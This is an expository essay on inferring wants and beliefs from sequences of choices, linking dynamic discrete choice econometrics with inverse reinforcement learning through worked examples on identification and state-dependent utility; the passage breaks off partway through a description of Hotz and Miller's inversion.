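# Separating preferences from beliefs in sequential decisions

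## Inferring wants and expectations from a sequence of choices: the basic model

Economists and machine-learning researchers both try to infer preferences from behaviour over time. They have a log of what agents did and in what circumstances, such as workers taking or leaving jobs, drivers choosing routes or physicians choosing treatments, but the log does not record why. Economists use dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that estimates rewards from observed sequences of choices among a few actions. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) traces it back to Wolpin (1984), Pakes (1986) and Rust (1987). Machine-learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations and began with a paper by Ng and Russell in 2000. The two fields developed separately, with different vocabularies, but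 Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they share the same mathematical framework.

A choice reflects both what a person wants and what they expect to happen. A woman may take a job because she likes the work, or she may dislike it but expect a year of employment to raise her family's income later. Her employment record looks the same either way. *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) studies this decision using a long-running American household survey, and its set-up is a convenient introduction to the model that both fields use.

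### The parts of the model

The basic model is the Markov decision process. At each date the agent is in some state s, which contains everything relevant to the decision. An and colleagues use household income as the state and divide it into three levels: low (up to 17,000 a year), medium (up to 150,000) and high. The agent then chooses an action a. The women in the survey have two possible actions, working and not working.

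The reward function r(s,a) represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each state. Economists call it flow utility or per-period utility. It covers only the present period, such as whether the woman enjoys the job this year and what she gives up at home to do it. Anything the job may bring later is counted in the rewards in the states it leads to.

Those later states are uncertain, and the model needs two sets of probabilities for them, where most textbooks have one. The true probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s is p(s′|s,a), and the probability the agent believes in is b(s′|s,a). These subjective transition probabilities may be badly wrong. An and colleagues estimate that women in medium-income households thought they had a 55.6% chance of still being in the medium bracket a year later if they worked, while the frequency in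 the data was 92.1%. The first figure depends on their other assumptions, because they inferred the women's beliefs from their choices rather than asking about them. Most applied work avoids the distinction by assuming rational expectations, meaning that b equals p.

The last part of the model is a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which sets how much future rewards count. An and colleagues use 0.95 a year, so a reward ten years away has about 60% of the weight of the same reward today. Researchers usually fix β in advance because they cannot infer it from choices without further assumptions.

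The model produces a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Economists call these conditional choice probabilities and use "policy" to mean taxes and regulations. With enough data from one unchanging environment, an observer can learn π as precisely as desired, but observing behaviour there can't reveal anything more about the agent.

The agent wants the largest expected sum of rewards, with each later period discounted by a further factor of β and with the expectation taken under its own beliefs. Richard Bellman's equation turns this long-range problem into a one-step one. If V(s) is the value of being in state s and acting as well as possible from then on, then

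V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ b(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

The value of a state is the highest total, across the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value the agent expects from the next state. The term β Σₛ′ b(s′|s,a) V(s′) is the continuation value. It mixes wants with expectations, since V(s′) contains future rewards and b weights them by the agent's beliefs about which state comes next. The reward plus the continuation value is the value of a particular action, which both fields often write as Q(s,a).

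V appears on both sides of the equation, but one can find it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Because β is below 1, each repetition multiplies the error by at most β, and the guesses converge on a single answer. The calculation is simpler when there is a known last period. An and colleagues treat age 60 as the end of working life, solve the final year and work backwards.

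### Why choices look random

Bellman's equation implies that, barring exact ties, one action is best in each state, so people with the same wants and beliefs who are in the same state should all do the same thing. In practice, their choices differ. If even one woman stays at home when work is the best action under the model, her choice refutes the model, which gives that choice probability zero.

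Econometricians respond that the observer sees only part of the state. On each date the agent also has a taste shock ε(a) for each action, from things like a sick child, a pleasant offer or a bad back. She knows her shocks and chooses the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). Her choice is not random to her, but an observer who cannot see ε can give only a probability that she works.

Turning this into a formula takes an assumption about how the shocks vary. Rust, extending Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices, let them follow the Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, with mean zero and a common scale σ, drawn afresh for each action and date. The shocks must also have no effect on the next state beyond their effect on the action. Take σ = 1 and ignore a constant that shifts all shocks equally. The derivation is then short:

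1. The total Q(s,a) + ε(a) falls below a number x with probability exp(−e^(Q(s,a) − x)).
2. The chance that action a's total lands at x while every other total falls below x is proportional to e^(Q(s,a) − x) · exp(−S e^(−x)), where S is the sum of e^Q over all the actions.
3. Adding up over every possible x leaves e^(Q(s,a)) / S.

Putting the scale back gives the logit formula, which machine-learning researchers call softmax:

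π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ).

The shocks also change the value of a state, because the agent expects to take advantage of them. Bellman's equation then uses a smooth version of the maximum, V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ).

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning derive the same formulas without hidden shocks. They suppose that the agent chooses probabilities and receives a bonus for spreading them out, equal to σ times the entropy of the policy, H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. In a given state the agent maximises Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + σH. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the derivative with respect to each probability equals the same constant at the maximum. It follows that log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a)/σ plus a term that is the same for every action, which is the logit formula again. Substituting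 it back into the objective gives σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), the same smooth value as before.

The two theories match because the entropy bonus in one equals the average taste shock that the agent receives in the other. An agent with taste shocks picks an unpopular action only when that action's shock is unusually large. Under the Gumbel assumption, the average shock attached to a chosen action is exactly −σ log π(a|s). Averaging this over the agent's choices gives σH, which is the entropy bonus.

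Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that, given the same rewards, discount factor and transition probabilities, a model with shocks of unit scale and one with an entropy bonus of unit weight yield the same values, policy and distribution over recorded histories. This means that no one can distinguish the two models from a log of states and actions, however long.

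Taste shocks and the entropy bonus still mean different things. With taste shocks, the woman who stays at home on a particular date is doing what is best for her. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the entropy bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which matters for modelling people, who often choose suboptimally in complicated tasks. Rawat and Rust are sceptical of the bonus as psychology because they see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They mention one rationale, due to Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the cost of gathering information before choosing, but that account covers a single choice, not a sequence. Their objection seems right for people but has less force for artificial agents, since engineers sometimes build in the bonus to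 keep a learning system trying new actions.

A third approach, Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (2007), is easy to confuse with these. It also puts values into the logit formula, but takes them from Bellman's original equation, which uses a hard maximum. The agent it models makes errors in its current choice but plans as if it will make none later. Its values therefore differ from those in the other two approaches, and the equivalence does not extend to it.

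### Reading values off choices

The logit formula also runs backwards. Divide the probability of one action by that of another, take logarithms, and the denominator cancels:

σ log [ π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

The log-odds of two actions equal the difference in their values, measured in units of σ. Choice probabilities can therefore be inverted to recover differences between Q-values, but not the level of any Q. Hotz and Miller based a practical estimation method on this inversion in 1993. The model in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) is less standard because agents give extra weight to the present, but choice probabilities still depend only on differences between values.

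The scale σ must also be chosen, because doubling both σ and every reward leaves behaviour unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) follows the usual practice of setting σ to 1, so that rewards are measured in units of the randomness in choice.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of women in medium-income households work. The log-odds are log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so working is worth 0.85 more than staying at home. This is the sum of the difference in reward and the difference in continuation value. Let the reward for staying at home be zero, the discount factor be 0.95, and high income be worth 2 more than medium income. If women believe that working raises their chance of moving from medium to high income by 40 percentage points, the difference in continuation value is 0.95 ×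 0.4 × 2 = 0.76, which leaves a reward of 0.09 for working. If they believe the increase is 10 points, with the value of high income held fixed, the same 70% implies a reward of 0.66.

### What data can settle

Econometricians call a quantity identified if only one value of it is compatible with unlimited data and the stated assumptions. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, describes this as a question to settle before any estimation: would knowing the whole population that the data come from be enough to know the quantity? For instance, when a coin flip decides who gets a treatment, the average effect is identified because it equals the difference in average outcomes between the treated and untreated groups. In the job example, the value difference of 0.85 is identified once one accepts the logit model.

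Partial identification is the intermediate case, in which data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a set of values but not to a single value. An analyst who accepts the other numbers above but knows only that women expect a gain of between 10 and 40 points can conclude only that the reward for working is between 0.09 and 0.66.

A normalisation sets an unknown to a chosen value so that the rest can be computed, as when the reward for staying at home was set to zero. In a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story to zero, which let them work out the reward for reading the next episode. Some normalisations, like σ = 1, only choose units. Fixing the reward of one action in every state is a stronger assumption, and Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong value can make predictions about new circumstances inaccurate even when the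 model fits past behaviour perfectly.

An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some observed variable affects one part of the model but not another. For example, news that a husband's employer is about to expand might change what a woman expects of the family's future income without changing how much she enjoys her own job this year. Similarly, a variable that shifts demand but not supply lets an observer trace out the supply curve. Lewbel describes how Philip Wright noticed as early as 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upward, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand.

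A counterfactual is a prediction of how the agent would act if the environment or the payoffs changed, such as how many of these women would work if the government cut taxes on second earners.

### Two fields, two uses

Most of the vocabulary translates directly.

| Dynamic discrete choice | Inverse reinforcement learning | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Flow or per-period utility | Reward function | What the agent wants, r |
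| Conditional choice probabilities | Policy | How often it takes each action, π |
| Choice-specific value | Q-function | Reward plus continuation value, Q |
| Multinomial logit | Softmax | The formula linking Q to π |
| Extreme value taste shocks | Entropy bonus | The source of apparent randomness |
| Reduced-form model | Imitation learning | A description of π with no attempt to infer r |

In inverse reinforcement learning, a planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. It includes the agent's beliefs and any biases and errors, so the Markov decision process with logit choice is one planner among many.

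The purposes differ more than the mathematics. Economists mostly want to predict the effects of government policies, including untried ones. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, and the rates have varied so little that past data provide almost no evidence of what a cut would do. In a 2022 study described by Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want and then simulated the market under other taxes. In the simulations, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

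Machine-learning researchers more often want to train an agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, which is easy to write for chess but very hard for cleaning a table or driving considerately. Researchers can instead infer the reward from demonstrations by people who do the task well, then train the machine to maximise it. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a team working on Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the recommended routes were 16–24% better on the team's measure of quality. An engineer who only needs to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour can tolerate a reward function that has some of the drivers' expectations mixed into it. The mixing becomes a problem when a car trained on city driving has to drive on country roads, where the same actions lead to different states.

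## Why wants and expectations are harder to recover together than singly

Wants and expectations are already hard to separate in a single choice, so the difficulty does not come from watching people over time. Decision theorists noticed this problem early on and mostly set it aside. One line of arithmetic is enough to show it for a single choice, and it gets worse in sequences of choices.

### One choice, many explanations

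The standard theory of choice under uncertainty holds that people maximise expected utility. In this theory a "state" is one way an uncertain matter may turn out, such as a patient recovering, and not the circumstances in which the agent acts. An option f gives the person some prize f(s) in each state s. She values the option by multiplying the utility of each prize by the probability she gives to its state, and adding up:

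value of f = Σₛ μ(s) uₛ(f(s)).

Here μ(s) is her belief that state s will occur, and uₛ is her utility for prizes in that state. The subscript allows the same sum of money to be worth more to her in one state than in another.

The formula multiplies every probability by a utility. For any other set of probabilities μ̃, none of them zero, replacing each uₛ with uₛ · μ(s)/μ̃(s) leaves all the products unchanged. For example, if the new probability of a state is half the old one, its utilities double. The new probabilities and utilities therefore rank every option exactly as the old ones did, so even someone who knew how she would choose between any two options could not tell which pair was hers.

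Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives an example with numbers. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness, has left a man paralysed, and he may or may not recover within a year. His wife can buy insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent between buying it and going without. Buying leaves her $10,000 down if he recovers and $90,000 up if he does not. Let a dollar be worth γ₁ to her if he recovers and γ₂ if he stays paralysed. Her indifference then means that

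10 μ₁γ₁ = 90 μ₂γ₂.

If money matters to her equally either way, she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But she may well value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth nine times as much to her in that case, the same indifference puts his chances at 50%. If it is worth 81 times as much, his chances are 10%. More bets on his recovery will not show which probability she holds, because her answers all depend on the same two products, the chance of each outcome multiplied by the value of a dollar to her in that outcome.

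Tsakas lists insurance, legal judgments, house purchases and medical decisions as areas where people plausibly care about the state itself as well as what they get in it. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) extends expected utility to agents who also care about what would have happened had they decided differently. In that model too, neither the probability nor the utility is identified as long as one compares decisions under a single fixed distribution of outcomes.

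### Savage's assumption

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, still the usual account of how choices reveal beliefs, removes the freedom by assuming that utility is the same in every state. The wife's two dollars must then be worth the same, γ₁ = γ₂, so 90% is the only answer. Any other answer would require multiplying the utilities of different states by different factors, which the assumption forbids.

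Savage's postulates about preferences can be checked against choices, and two of them seem to support this assumption. Under the third postulate, roughly, a person who prefers one prize to another outright also prefers it within any state that affects her choices at all. Under the fourth, which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the stakes. If someone's choices pass both tests, her utility may appear to be the same in every state.

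That conclusion is a mistake, and Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, shows why with four versions of a case that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. If she lives, x dollars are worth x to him. The versions differ in what x dollars are worth to him if she dies:

- He turns cautious, and they are worth √x. His preferred bets now change with the stakes, which violates the fourth postulate.
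- He renounces the world, and they are worth −x. He would then rather have less money than more, which violates the third.
- He is so devastated that they are worth the same whatever x is. His choices satisfy every postulate. Since he never pays anything for money he would receive after her death, Savage's method concludes that he thinks her death impossible, though he may think it as likely as not.
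- He is downhearted and enjoys everything half as much, so they are worth x/2. Again his choices satisfy every postulate. If he thinks the operation has an even chance, his bets weigh money at ½ if she lives and ¼ if she dies, and Savage's method reads this as a belief that she has two chances in three.

The first two husbands are not a serious problem, because an observer can detect them from their choices. The other two satisfy Savage's postulates but still mislead the observer. The postulates guarantee that some state-independent utility fits the choices, but many state-dependent ones fit equally well. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that choices alone don't make Savage's probabilities unique, so these probabilities can't give Bayesian statistics the behavioural foundation that many people thought they did. Baccelli shows that, without assuming state-independent utility,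 an observer can infer only that Mr Smith gives an event a probability above zero if his choices respond to what he gets in that event. The observer can't even infer that he thinks one event is more likely than another.

Savage answered Aumann by describing the prizes more fully. The prize becomes "$50 and my wife is dead" rather than just $50, and it need not be worth as much as "$50 and my wife is alive". Baccelli objects that the theory then has to include absurd options, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation succeeded" in the state where the operation failed. He also thinks the move goes too far because it would rule out state-dependent utility by definition, and economists who study insurance have good uses for the concept. Savage conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious and added, in a remark that Tsakas quotes, "I am willing to live with it until something better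 comes along".

How much the assumption matters depends on how the beliefs will be used. Tsakas points out that every pair of preferences and beliefs that fits the wife's choices makes the same predictions about her insurance, so an insurer can use whichever is convenient. But predicting whether she will book a holiday for next summer requires her actual belief about her husband's recovery. The assumption is safest when the person has no personal stake in the event. A bet on the weather in a distant city probably does reveal what the bettor expects, but people usually do have a personal stake in the events that bear on their most consequential decisions.

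Even when the utility scale is fixed, data may separate preferences from beliefs poorly. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) examines choices made by language models, with the zero and unit of the utility scale set in advance. Choices under uncertainty gave precise estimates of expected utilities but little information about beliefs and utilities separately, because a change in one could almost compensate for a change in the other. This result concerns estimation and doesn't prove that separating them is impossible, though the distinction may not matter in practice to an analyst with a finite data set.

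### Recovering beliefs when utility varies with the state

Theorists unwilling to rely on Savage's assumption have mostly looked for ways to change the probabilities while keeping the utilities fixed. If the product of a probability and a utility changes while the utility stays the same, we can infer something about the probability.

Drèze began this line of work in his doctoral dissertation of 1958. People can often influence the events they bet on, by dieting for instance, and so they choose among probabilities as well as prizes. A later and simpler version of his theory shows how this helps. Suppose the wife in Tsakas's example could hire a therapist, which would raise the chance of recovery from π to π′. The analyst looks for two bets such that swapping one for the other is worth exactly as much to her with the therapist as without. (She can show this by her attitude to two coin tosses.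 One gives her either the therapist with the first bet or no therapist with the second, and the other reverses the pairings. If the swap is worth the same either way, she is indifferent between the tosses.) Write Δ₁ for the utility she gains from the swap if her husband recovers and Δ₂ for the gain if he does not. Equal worth means

π′Δ₁ + (1 − π′)Δ₂ = πΔ₁ + (1 − π)Δ₂,

which rearranges to (π′ − π)(Δ₁ − Δ₂) = 0. Since the therapist makes a difference, Δ₁ must equal Δ₂. The analyst now has a change in prizes that is worth the same to her in both states, and can use it to put the two utilities on one scale. Ordinary bets then reveal the probabilities.

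The method assumes that hiring the therapist does not itself change what money is worth to her once she knows how her husband is. It also needs enough ways to change the odds. Drèze imagines a sailor planning to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm builds. The sailor may avoid the storm, meet it and suffer minor damage, or meet it and lose his mast. Taking on a volunteer crew changes the odds between minor damage and dismasting, but not the weather. Waiting for tomorrow's forecast changes the odds of a storm. With three states, the method needs three sets of probabilities, none of which is a mixture of the others. The two actions together provide these, but neither is enough alone. Drèze admits that the full condition will fail in many situations, probably most.

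It fails completely for Mr Smith, who can do nothing about the operation. Drèze and Rustichini likewise conclude in a survey that when people cannot influence events, their choices do not identify their probabilities. For such cases they suggest using hypothetical preferences, an approach for which Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) had already given axioms in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*. That paper adds to a person's actual preferences the ones he would have if the states had stipulated probabilities, and requires the two to be consistent.

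Baccelli describes a related result by Karni and Schmeidler. Mr Smith's bets first give the product of probability and utility for each state. He then ranks lotteries over outcomes like "$50 and the operation has succeeded", with the chance of every outcome stated. His own view of the operation plays no part in this ranking, so it reveals his utilities alone. If his preferences over bets and lotteries agree within each state, dividing the products by the utilities gives his beliefs. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises the result and proves that the probabilities are unique, except for states in which he finds all prizes equally desirable, so the method cannot fully recover the devastated husband's beliefs.

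Nobody can actually make the choices in the second ranking. Mr Smith would have to choose between a world where the operation has a 90% chance and a world where it has a 20% chance, and he lives in only one. He can say which he would prefer, but that is a statement rather than a choice. Baccelli thinks any complete solution must go beyond choices in some way like this. The limits on Drèze's method suggest that this is right and, if so, behaviour alone is not enough to recover beliefs.

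More recent work uses new information, which presumably changes people's beliefs but not their tastes. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019) shows that the frequencies with which people choose each option identify both their beliefs and their state-dependent utilities if the analyst observes those frequencies under two information conditions, one strictly more informative than the other. One condition is enough if the analyst already knows how the signals relate to the truth. The method covers matters that nobody can influence, and Lu applies it to bias in hiring, lending and medical advice. Tsakas's only reservation is that estimating choice frequencies under several conditions may require a lot of data.

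Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, gives the example of an employer who hires applicants from one group more often than from another. The employer may wrongly believe that the favoured group does better work, or may judge both groups correctly but get more satisfaction when someone from the favoured group succeeds. The difference matters because accurate statistics might change the employer's hiring in the first case but would not in the second. Duraj shows that an analyst can tell the two cases apart by also recording how the hires turned out, provided the options the employer faces vary enough. The result still relies on Savage's assumption that utility does not depend on the state.

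Tsakas's own proposal is to infer the wife's beliefs from bets on a related event in which she has no stake. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the drug. His wife cares strongly about whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she has no reason to care whether he took the drug or the placebo. Her bets on which one he took, made conditional on his recovering or not, should therefore reveal her beliefs in the ordinary way. Say she gives an 80% chance that he had the drug if he recovers and 40% if he does not. These average to the known 50% only if she puts his overall chance of recovery at 25%. She then gives recovery on the placebo a probability of 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, and since half the patients get the placebo, she believes his chance of recovering without the drug is 10%. Savage's assumption put that belief at 90%. Combined with the 10% figure,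 her insurance choice implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he does not.

The numbers are invented, but the gap between 90% and 10% gives a fair idea of how much the assumption can change the result. Tsakas doesn't claim to avoid assumptions either. The method assumes that she has no stake in the drug once she knows the outcome, that the placebo doesn't change her belief, and that she accepts the 50%. Her choices might refute these assumptions but can never confirm them. They are easier to believe than the claim that she has no stake in her husband's health, and more believable assumptions seem to me the most that any of these methods can offer.

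### The same problem over time

An analyst of sequential choices has to factor the same products but can do so in more ways. In one-shot theory, the probability of a state does not usually depend on the option chosen. *Expected Utility in 3D* (2018) notes that if a representation can vary with the act, infinitely many more representations fit the same preferences. A Markov decision process has this kind of dependence because the subjective transition probabilities b(s′|s,a) differ from action to action. An and colleagues report that Charles Manski warned econometricians of the consequence in 1993: observed choices can be consistent with many combinations of expectations and preferences.

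A small example shows what this does to predictions. A student decides whether to study. Studying costs her 1 now and, with a probability she believes to be q, brings a prize worth R next period. If she doesn't study she pays nothing and gets nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9 and taste shocks of unit scale, the log-odds of her studying are −1 + 0.9qR. Suppose that students in her position study 69% of the time. The log-odds are then 0.8, so qR must be 2, and every pair with that product fits equally well. Here are three of them, with what each predicts if the school changes the prize:

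| Believed chance, q | Value of prize, R | Study now | Study if the prize is certain | Study if the prize is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 69% | 93% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 69% | 78% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 69% | over 99.9% | 93% |

Knowing either the students' estimate of their chances or the prize's value to them would give the other. If a survey showed that they put their chances at one in two, the prize would have to be worth 4. If the prize were known to be worth 10, they would have to put their chances at one in five. Without either number, more data of the same kind would not separate the two. Observing a million more students would make the 69% more precise, but the same pairs would still fit equally well.

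Since q cannot exceed 1, the prize must be worth at least 2 to them, so R is partially identified.

Some counterfactuals can be predicted without knowing which row is true. If a school doubles the prize, R doubles and so does the product qR, so all three rows give 93%. A guarantee instead sets q to 1, and its effect depends on how far q was from 1 before. Students in the second row already thought the prize nearly certain and hardly respond, while those in the third thought they had a small chance at a very valuable prize and respond much more.

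If the school introduced the guarantee and 93% of students then studied, the analyst could infer that R = 4 and q = 0.5. This again uses Drèze's idea of making a known change in the probabilities while holding utility fixed. It works only if students believe the guarantee and value a certain prize as much as one they might have missed.

The example is simpler than real problems because it leaves only one unknown on each side. Suppose the analyst knows that q is 0.5 but does not know the cost of studying, c. The log-odds of studying are now −c + 0.45R. A cost of 1 with a prize of 4 fits the 69%, and so does a cost of 2 with a prize of about 6.2, so knowing q is not enough to recover what students want. The two pairs also give different predictions for the guarantee, under which 93% of students would study in the first case and 97% in the second.

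Recovering beliefs from known wants has the same problem. Suppose there are two prizes, a large one worth 4 and a small one worth 2. For their choices to have log-odds of 0.8, students must expect a prize worth 2 on average. They may be sure of the small one, or think they have an even chance of the large one and no chance of the small one, or anything in between. Recovering wants or beliefs alone still takes assumptions, but fewer than recovering both together.

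### Counting the unknowns

For example, a model might have three states and two actions, with the discount factor and the scale of the taste shocks fixed. The analyst sees only the policy, which gives three known numbers, one per state, because the probability of the first action determines the probability of the second.

The reward function has 6 numbers, one for each combination of state and action. The agent's beliefs have 12 free numbers. For each combination, the agent has probabilities for three possible next states, and because these sum to one, two of them determine the third.

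| What the analyst already knows | Unknown numbers | Choice probabilities | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Rewards | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Neither | 18 | 3 | 15 |

When the analyst knows the agent's beliefs, one number per state remains undetermined, and fixing the reward of one action in each state supplies it. Fixing those rewards still leaves 12 numbers undetermined if the beliefs are unknown too.

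The gap between the number of unknowns and the number of choice probabilities widens quickly as models grow. With S states and A actions, there are S(A − 1) choice probabilities, SA rewards and SA(S − 1) free beliefs. Ten states and two actions give 10 choice probabilities, 20 rewards and 180 beliefs, so the shortfall is 10 for rewards alone, 170 for beliefs alone and 190 for both together. The number of rewards grows in proportion to the number of states, while the number of beliefs grows roughly with its square.

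(Rawat and Rust print a different total in their survey. They include the discount factor, count rewards after fixing one per state, and treat every transition probability as free although each set must sum to one. They also write that there are more equations than unknowns, when the shortage is of equations.)

We cannot determine 18 numbers from 3, but the size of a shortfall only roughly measures how much remains unknown. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and this can rule out many possibilities, as it ruled out prizes below 2 in the study example. On the other hand, knowing the rewards may not help us infer beliefs at all. If the rewards are the same in every state, the agent does not care which state comes next, so she behaves the same way whatever she expects.

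### Free beliefs can justify any policy

The pairs of wants and beliefs that fit the behaviour can also differ widely. If beliefs are unrestricted, the same behaviour is optimal for agents who want opposite things, so an analyst can't infer even the gist of someone's wants from behaviour alone.

Suppose the reward r(s) depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. Let M be the reward in the best state and m the reward in the worst. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. Take any such policy, even one that looks foolish, and suppose the agent believes that in every state the policy's action is certain to lead to the best state, while every other action leads to the worst.

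The policy is optimal for this agent. Her reward in the present period is r(s) whatever she does. She can get at most M in each later period, and she believes that following the policy gives her exactly that. If she departs from it even once, she expects m instead of M in the following period, and she can never make up the loss. She therefore expects departing to make her worse off, as long as she cares about the future at all.

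The argument holds whichever state is best. If we replace the reward r(s) with −r(s), the best and worst states change places, and if we also swap them in the beliefs, the same policy is optimal again. We can't tell from watching someone water a plant every morning whether she wants it to live and thinks water keeps it alive, or wants it dead and thinks water will rot the roots.

The agent need not be certain of things that events will contradict by tomorrow. Suppose she believes that the policy's action leads to the best state with probability p, that any other action does so with a lower probability p′, and that otherwise the worst state follows. If she plans to keep to the policy, her prospects beyond the next period are the same whichever state she reaches, so the best state is worth M − m more to her than the worst. A single departure then lowers her expected utility by β(p − p′)(M −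 m), which is positive however close the two probabilities are. Even beliefs of 51% and 49% are therefore enough to make the policy optimal for her. With beliefs that close, the gardener could watch her plants for a very long time before she had much reason to drop her mistaken view of watering.

The result carries over to agents whose choices look random. In the logit model, with taste shocks of scale σ, let π_max and π_min be the largest and smallest choice probabilities anywhere in the policy, with π_min above zero. Some set of beliefs makes the reward r(s) produce that policy exactly whenever

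M − m ≥ (σ/β) log(π_max / π_min).

To see why, we can look for beliefs under which the value of each state is V(s) = r(s) + C, with the same constant C for every state. The logit formula then requires the agent to expect a next-period value of (C + σ log π(a|s))/β from action a. She can expect any value between m + C and M + C if she believes the action leads to a suitable mixture of the worst and best states. The inequality is the condition for some C to put all the required values in that range. If every action has a probability between 10% and 90%, σ is 1 and β is 0.9, a spread in rewards of about 2.44 is enough. The opposite reward has the same spread, so it can also fit the observed choices.

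The proof requires rewards that depend only on the state. When actions carry their own penalties, beliefs can't explain some behaviour. If the prize for studying were worth 1, no belief about winning it could lead 69% of students to accept the penalty for studying, because even a certain prize would be worth only 0.9 to them now. Knowing an action's penalty therefore limits the behaviour that beliefs can explain. But this limit disappears if the analyst also allows for systematic errors, since the students might be bad at weighing penalties.

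The hostile gardener is implausible given what else people know about gardeners, including that most of them have seen what water does to plants. To use that knowledge, an analyst must turn it into an assumption about how beliefs relate to the facts. The simplest assumption is that the beliefs are correct.

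## Assuming expectations are correct and recovering wants

Both fields usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. The analyst can then estimate those beliefs from the same log that records the agent's choices, which leaves only the rewards unknown. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that counting is enough, because the share of occasions on which state s′ followed action a in state s converges to the true probability, provided every combination of state and action keeps recurring.

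There are good reasons to assume that people's expectations are correct. A commuter who has driven the same route for ten years has seen more of its traffic than any researcher, and she loses time whenever she misjudges it. If a researcher can work out the odds of a delay from a few months of records, she has probably worked them out too. Under this assumption, an analyst also can't invent beliefs to fit the behaviour. For example, the analyst can't claim that a gardener waters her plants because she wants them dead and believes water will kill them, since watering keeps plants alive.

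Assuming that expectations are correct helps most with prediction. To simulate a new car tax, an economist needs to know what drivers will expect once the tax is in force. Under rational expectations, they will expect whatever is then true. An economist who had estimated mistaken beliefs would also need a theory of how the mistakes will change. The assumption is easier to accept in inverse reinforcement learning, where the demonstrator is usually an expert at the task.

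### When experience can teach the odds

People see only what follows the actions they take. In the model with taste shocks, a woman's full state, including the shocks, determines her choice, so no one in that state ever sees where the other action would have led. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, take this argument from Manski and conclude that experience alone can't give people correct beliefs about the actions they reject.

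The assumption that expectations are correct can be defended using a condition already built into the logit model, that taste shocks affect the next state only through the action. Two women in the same recorded state then face the same odds of each next state if they take the same action, whatever their shocks. A woman who goes out to work can therefore learn what staying at home leads to by watching a neighbour in the same state who stayed home because her child was sick.

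Assuming that expectations are correct is not enough to recover wants if the data omit a persistent factor that affects both choices and outcomes. Suppose that poor health both keeps some women at home and lowers their families' later income, and that the survey doesn't record health. A healthy woman who knows this will expect her family to lose less income if she stays at home than theirs did. An analyst who can't see health will attribute the whole loss to staying at home, so the estimated probabilities will differ from the ones she acts on.

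Shocks that hit everyone at once cause a different problem. A survey may follow ten thousand households for five years, but it covers only one five-year stretch of the economy. If a recession arrives in the third year, the share of households that lose income that year reflects a recession they may not have seen coming. Adding households doesn't help, since they all lived through the same recession. Magnac and Thesmar count the date as part of the state, so in their model correct expectations mean that people know such shocks in advance. They call this "quite a strong assumption".

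Rational expectations are therefore most believable for decisions that people repeat often in stable conditions, such as choosing a route or restocking a shop. They are less believable for decisions such as choosing a degree or a date to retire. People can learn about these from others, but mostly from those who chose years ago.

### From choice probabilities to rewards

Once the analyst has the true transition probabilities p, and has fixed the discount factor β and the scale σ of the taste shocks, Hotz and Miller's inversion leads to the rewards. It needs one anchor action a₀ whose reward the analyst already knows in every state. The calculation has three steps:

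1. The log-odds of any two actions give the difference between their Q-values.
2. The logit formula implies that V(s) = Q(s,a) − σ log π(a|s) for every action. Writing this out for the anchor gives V(s) = r(s,a₀) − σ log π(a₀|s) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a₀) V(s′). There is one such equation for each state and one unknown V(s) for each state, and because β is below 1 the equations have exactly one solution.
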